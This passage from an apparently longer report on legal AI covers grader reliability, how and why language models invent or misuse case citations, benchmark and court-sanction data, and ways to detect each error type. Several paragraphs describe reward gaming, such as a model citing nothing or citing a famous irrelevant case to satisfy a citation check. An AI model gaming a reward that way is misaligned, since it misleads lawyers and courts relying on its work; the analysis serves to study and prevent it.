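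The case scores are not very reliable. The grader was a version of GPT-5.5, and its marks for single answers correlated at 0.91 with human reviewers' marks on the exams but only 0.31 with lawyers' marks on the cases. On the cases, it gave GPT-5.5 High 92.8 out of 100 and one version of Gemini 3 Flash 73.3. Two lawyers, who marked only ten of the prompts, gave GPT-5.5 High 77.9 and the Gemini model 85.4. The grader may have favoured its own family of models.

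The difference in agreement is a reason to use exams in training. When an examiner has written a reference answer, a model grader can mark thousands of attempts with reasonable accuracy, which it apparently cannot yet do for arguments about real cases. A developer could test whether exam training carries over to real cases by training one copy of a model on exam questions with explanations and another on the same amount of text from opinions. Lawyers would then mark both copies' answers on cases decided after the training data ended.

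### What the examiner has already done

In the dermatologist problem, the examiner has done much of a judge's work in advance. The facts do not include who put the wrong label on the bottle. At a trial, Penelope might say that the bottle arrived mislabeled, Ioannis might say that she filled it herself, and the judge would have to decide whom to believe. The official answer treats Penelope as negligent. Antonis also wants €2,500 for surgery and €75,000 for his distress, and neither article sets an amount for the distress of a burned face.

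Chlapanis and colleagues acknowledge that real problems often require interpretation and ethical judgment, particularly where the law gives no explicit answer. Exams can leave some room for this. German examiners, for instance, must accept any defensible solution. But a candidate who gets the dermatologist problem wrong only loses a few marks, and the answer doesn't oblige anyone to pay Antonis. A judge has to give reasons that Penelope can challenge on appeal and that, in a system of precedent, lawyers for later patients can cite.

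One reply is that judges also sat exams with tidy facts and settled rules, and the habits they formed there are useful on the bench. This is a good reason to use exams early in training. A model that overlooks article 922 when given the text will not do better when it has to find the article itself. In the war crimes experiment, law students followed the precedent but experienced judges did not, so exam habits may also protect against some of the influences that judges leave out of their opinions.

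The reply is a weaker argument for using bar exam questions alone. American judges have usually spent years dealing with clients, witnesses and opposing lawyers since their last exam. Passing is also weaker evidence of a model's ability than of a person's. A person who can answer 150 multiple-choice questions on law can almost certainly also tell when a witness is dodging a question, so the exam doesn't need to test people on that skill.

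Brazil selects judges through competitive exams in which candidates must write complete civil and criminal judgments. *Magis-Bench* (Pires and Bonás, 2026) tests 23 models on 74 questions from eight of these exams. Four models graded the answers, and even the best model tested scored below 70% of the maximum. These questions are much closer to a judge's work than multiple-choice questions are, but 74 are far too few to train a model, though enough to test one.

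## Invented and misused citations

Candidates can usually state a rule in an American bar exam essay without citing the case it comes from. Lawyers and judges have to cite a source, so a model trained on their writing will produce citations too. Some of these are to cases that do not exist, and others are to real cases that do not support the point.

### Why models invent cases

A US case citation, such as *Strickland v. Washington*, 466 U.S. 668 (1984), gives the parties, the volume of the law reports, an abbreviation for the series, the first page and the year. Millions of citations follow this pattern, so a model learns it easily. The details are much harder to learn. Nothing about the dispute implies that the decision starts on page 668, so the model has to memorise the number.

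Pretraining does not reward a model for indicating that it hasn't learned a citation. Suppose a model has learned that a case is in volume 466 but not on which page, and gives each of 1,000 pages the same probability. Its penalty for the page number is −log(1/1000), or about 6.9. Moving some of that probability to "page unknown" would increase the penalty, because the opinions in the training data nearly always give a page. When a user later asks for a citation, the model will produce a plausible page number, and it can produce a plausible case name and holding in the same way.

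If this explanation is right, models should do better on cases they have seen cited many times. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, found this pattern when they asked four models about US federal cases. Three of the four gave far fewer false answers about roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court decisions. All four did worse on decisions from the lower courts, where most people's cases are heard.

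Dahl and colleagues also cite mathematical work suggesting that language models must state some falsehoods. That limit applies to what a model produces from memory, so a developer can still look up every citation before the user sees it.

### What an invented citation takes away

In most subjects, a claim can be true even if the source cited for it does not exist, but a legal rule needs a source because it is law only if somebody with authority laid it down. Suppose the tenant in the deposit case cites a precedent for the rule that a landlord whose list is late loses the whole deposit. If the precedent does not exist, the date on the list still shows that it was late, but the tenant has not shown why that matters. A statute or another case might support the same rule, but somebody has to find it.

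The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, the claimant's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, including *Martinez v. Delta Airlines*. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

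### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Dahl and colleagues drew 5,000 cases from each of three levels of federal court and asked the four models more than 800,000 questions. On the questions they could check against records, the share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Meta's Llama 2. The table gives GPT-4's rates for the questions closest to citation.

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
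|---|---|---|---|
| What is its citation? | 69% false | 47% | 27% |
| Give a quotation from it | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| Name a case that it cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What is its central holding? | At least 60% | At least 83% | At least 77% |

The researchers had no answer key for the holdings, so they asked each question twice and counted contradictions. This method missed cases where a model gave the same wrong answer both times, so those rates are minimums.

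For the other three questions, GPT-4 first saw three example questions with answers. When it was asked to quote a district court case without these examples, only 0.1% of its replies were false. It cannot have memorized thousands of obscure opinions, so it must nearly always have declined to answer, which the researchers did not count as false. With the examples, 74% of its replies were false, apparently because the examples led it to answer instead of declining. Fine-tuning a model on briefs could also teach it to answer when it does not know a case, since lawyers do not write in briefs that they cannot recall one.

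### Research tools that look up the law

Legal publishers responded with tools that use retrieval, and some advertised them as free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools on 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that they could not pick questions the tools were known to fail. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

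| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | just over 17% |

Most of the errors described involve real documents. The Westlaw tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held. The Lexis tool described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the decision that had struck it down. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the same tool offered a real case that another judge had decided.

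The tools failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the Lexis tool's hallucinations, and reasoning errors contributed to 28%. For the Westlaw tool, the figures were 20% and 61%, which means it often found useful documents but drew wrong conclusions from them. Better search would have helped Lexis more than Westlaw.

Magesh and colleagues also noticed that the Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that it wrote the answer first, then added citations and left out any that Westlaw's own system had flagged as bad law. The user then got a false statement with no citation to check. A model could learn to do this if its reward only penalised bad citations, because citing nothing is the easiest way to avoid the penalty. To prevent this, the reward would also have to require support for each statement of law.

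These tools have changed since 2024, so the percentages no longer show their current error rates, but people still rely on the tools without checking their output. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### What newer models get wrong

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted one as invented if no such case existed or if the name and number belonged to different cases. The rate was around 25% for early models, fell to a low of 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, and was 6.57% for GPT-5.1 from late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief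 with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one invented citation at the lowest rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's rate. The true chances are probably lower because errors tend to cluster in the same documents.

These rates are much lower than those Dahl and colleagues found, partly because a model drafting a document can cite cases it learned in training, whereas Dahl and colleagues chose the cases at random.

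More recent tests have used statutes. In *NitiBench+* (2026), 33 models answered questions about Thai law from memory. The 13 proprietary models invented almost no citations, while some small open models invented up to 24% of the sections they cited. Statutes are an easier test than cases, because sections usually run in sequence. A model that guesses "section 420" of a code with 1,000 sections has probably named a real section, even if that section is about something else.

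Checking only whether a cited provision exists can miss most bad citations. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) classified 5,140 citations by 15 models and found that 1.6% were to provisions that did not exist, while 45.2% were to real provisions that did not support the claim. GPT-5.4 did best, with 90.3% of its citations correct. A model grader classified the citations, and it agreed with a legal team in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a bad citation.

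Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, report much worse results for US cases. They described the dispute from a real opinion to 21 models without search and asked which authorities the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. A model lost points for naming a relevant case that the court happened not to cite, so the scores do not measure how often the models invented cases or chose bad ones. Telling models to admit uncertainty made them decline more often but did not make the citations they gave more accurate.

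### Counting the errors that courts catch

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, started a database in 2025 of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. By late November 2026 it had 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The count for 2026 was 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth.

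The decline may be smaller than it looks. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years if Charlotin assigns cases to quarters by decision date. But the database contained only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). He must therefore have added more than 200 older cases since then, and he will probably find more from the recent quarters too.

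The database leaves out accusations that no court accepted and errors that nobody noticed. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," Charlotin told Robert, and he attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. He is right that 2,334 is tiny compared with the millions of cases courts handle every year. But that count is a minimum, and the errors missing from it are the most likely to have affected a result.

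### Are misused citations taking over?

In November 2026 the *Texas Lawyer* ran an article on the decline in fake citations, with a headline suggesting that subtler errors may be replacing them. Some judges have the same impression. In February the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law, as Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

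This can happen when a lawyer fixes the obvious error and leaves the rest. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. In a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false statements of law, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026).

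Misused citations are not new, so these examples do not establish a trend. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* already lists seven misrepresented cases alongside the invented ones. In June 2025 the *Houston Chronicle* found 11 made-up quotations attributed to real cases in one filing for the city's housing authority (Marks, 2025, *A legal filing by the Houston Housing Authority is full of fake quotations*). Courts may also be noticing errors they used to miss.

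Misused citations probably make up a growing share of the errors, since better tools remove invented cases first. Charlotin labels each entry as involving fabricated cases, false quotations or misrepresented cases, so someone could test this by comparing the labels quarter by quarter. It is unknown whether the number of misused citations has risen.

### False citations in judges' orders

An invented citation in a brief does the most harm if the judge accepts it. In June 2025 a Georgia appeals court vacated an order that relied on cases apparently invented by AI. The order seems to be the first known ruling in which a judge sided with a party who had cited such cases, according to *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025).

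Courts have also introduced errors themselves. In October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley reported that staff of two federal judges had used AI to draft inaccurate orders, which the judges had approved. Both judges had already withdrawn the orders. One of the judges was hearing the Mississippi case that an appeals court reassigned a year later.

In November 2026, the Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) reported on a New York bill that would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly rely on fabricated legal authority. Despite the headline, the bill would not make using AI misconduct in itself. It also makes exceptions for good-faith interpretation and for minor errors that a judge can correct quickly. The good-faith exception might protect a judge who cited a real case for something it did not hold, so the bill mainly covers fabricated authority,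 which is the easiest kind of error to catch. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a broader proposed rule in Texas, under which anyone who signs a filing would vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

A withdrawn order can remain in a training dataset long after the court has replaced it, just as a reversed opinion can. Opinions that punish lawyers for citing invented cases also repeat the names of those cases, so a model trained on the *Mata* decision will have seen the invented *Martinez v. Delta Airlines* in a genuine opinion. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases now mark invented authorities that appear in published decisions. Developers who train models on opinions need the same marks in their data.

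### Five errors and the data that could catch them

The errors below run roughly from easiest to hardest to detect, depending on how much a checker has to read.

| Error | Example in the deposit case | What to read | Useful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such case | The tenant cites a decision that no court made | An index of cases | Open collections of opinions |
| Wrong quotation | The opinion does not contain the quoted sentence | The text of the opinion | Full texts, and quotations with altered words |
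| Wrong holding | The court ruled for the landlord, but the tenant says it ruled for the tenant | The opinion, with understanding | Passages paired with claims they support or contradict |
| Overruled case | A later court rejected the rule | Later opinions | Citation networks with labels for how later courts treated the case |
| Irrelevant case | The case is about office leases, and the tenant rents a home | The opinion and the present case file | Lawyers' judgments on whether a case bears on a dispute |

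A model may cite a case that does not exist. A program can check for this by looking up the citation in CourtListener or the Caselaw Access Project, but it has to check the name as well as the number. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model gave 995 F.2d 348 as the citation for a case about grand jury subpoenas, but that citation belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A failed search does not prove that a case is invented, because open collections are incomplete. And a model rewarded only for citing cases that exist could earn the reward by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer, whether or not it is relevant.

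**Wrong quotation.** A program can also compare a quotation with the opinion, if it allows for the brackets and omissions that lawyers use. Replacing a word or two with synonyms is an easy way to make incorrect examples. But this check works only on text in quotation marks, so it would have passed the revised brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*.

**Wrong holding.** Data for checking holdings consists of passages paired with claims, and judicial opinions already contain many such pairs. Judges often follow a citation with a note in parentheses that starts "holding that" and summarizes another court's decision. A developer can make incorrect pairs by changing these summaries or by collecting real mistakes from models. Liu and colleagues did both, and of the 300 model-written holdings they checked from Dahl's study, they could confirm only 42 as correct.

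A common mistake is to attribute a party's position to the court. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the company behind the game *Second Life* had announced that it would recognise players' rights in their digital creations. The Westlaw tool reported this as the court's view. A developer could make similar examples from briefs by presenting a losing argument as the holding.

A citation network records which later decisions cite a precedent, but not whether they followed or rejected it. A decision that overrules a case nearly always cites it, so a program that counted citations as approval would treat the overruling as support. The Lexis tool made this mistake when it cited *People v. Lopez* in support of an earlier California case, *Arturo D.*, which *Lopez* had overruled.

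LexisNexis and Westlaw sell labels that show whether one case approves or rejects another. Dahl and colleagues used LexisNexis's labels, called Shepard's, to build 5,000 pairs of Supreme Court cases that agreed or disagreed. GPT-4 misjudged whether the cases agreed about 45% of the time, little better than guessing. In another test, they asked GPT-4 what year a case was overruled when it never had been, and it gave a year 53% of the time.

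Such labels need dates, because a brief from 2015 may properly rely on a case that a court overruled in 2022. They should also specify the point of law instead of putting a single warning flag on the whole case, because a case can be bad law on one question and still be binding on another.

**Irrelevant case.** The last error is the hardest because the citation may be entirely accurate. A speaker quoted by ABA Journal warned that AI tools might offer case law that applies in San Antonio but not in El Paso. Irrelevant citations were also common in CourtReasoner, even though the models could search for cases. The cases that courts cite are good examples of relevant ones, but courts leave out many others that would do as well, so only a lawyer who knows the dispute can supply reliable examples of irrelevant ones. In a milder version of the problem, GPT-5.4 tended to cite the facts accurately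 but excessively in human rights cases.

### Models as citation checkers

Reading every cited case takes lawyers a long time, so developers want models to do it. Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,000 excerpts of appeal briefs filed before 2022, half of them altered to contain errors, plus the 300 model-written holdings. With search tools, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the bad citations. It caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated holdings, but only 53% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

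Its F1 score, which takes false alarms into account, was only 55.0. Together with the 84.4%, this implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. A few of those warnings may have caught real errors, since the system also found errors in old briefs that no AI had written. About a quarter of the citations in the test were bad, so in a careful lawyer's brief, where nearly all of them are good, a larger share of the warnings would be false. A checker like this could help a lawyer decide what to reread, but as a training reward it would often punish a model for citing correctly.

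Chen and colleagues conclude from LegalCiteBench that models check citations better than they produce them. This is plausible, but one result casts doubt on the measurements. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 90.8 at verifying whether a case was the right authority, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.4. The small model scored 0.06 out of 100 at recalling what courts had cited, so it can hardly have known the cases better than Claude did. Either the task or the model grader, GPT-4o-mini, must have rewarded something other than knowledge of the cases.

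A system that uses retrieval can also show the source passage beside each claim. This would help litigants without lawyers most, because they rarely have access to commercial databases.

### Accurate citations in a losing argument

Suppose the landlord in the deposit case cites a precedent that says a cigarette burn goes beyond ordinary wear. The case exists, the quotation is exact, no court has overruled the decision, and it binds the judge. The photographs show a cigarette burn in the tenant's carpet. The citation would pass all five checks.

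The landlord still loses if the list arrived on day 45, because the precedent settles only the condition about damage. An argument can also fail because a witness lied about the burn, or because it ignores a more recent case on the same point. Even when both sides in a well-argued appeal cite real precedents accurately, one side usually loses.

Citation checks are therefore a useful filter but a poor reward on their own. A model trained only to pass them could write the landlord's argument perfectly, and it would not be rewarded for checking the date on the list.
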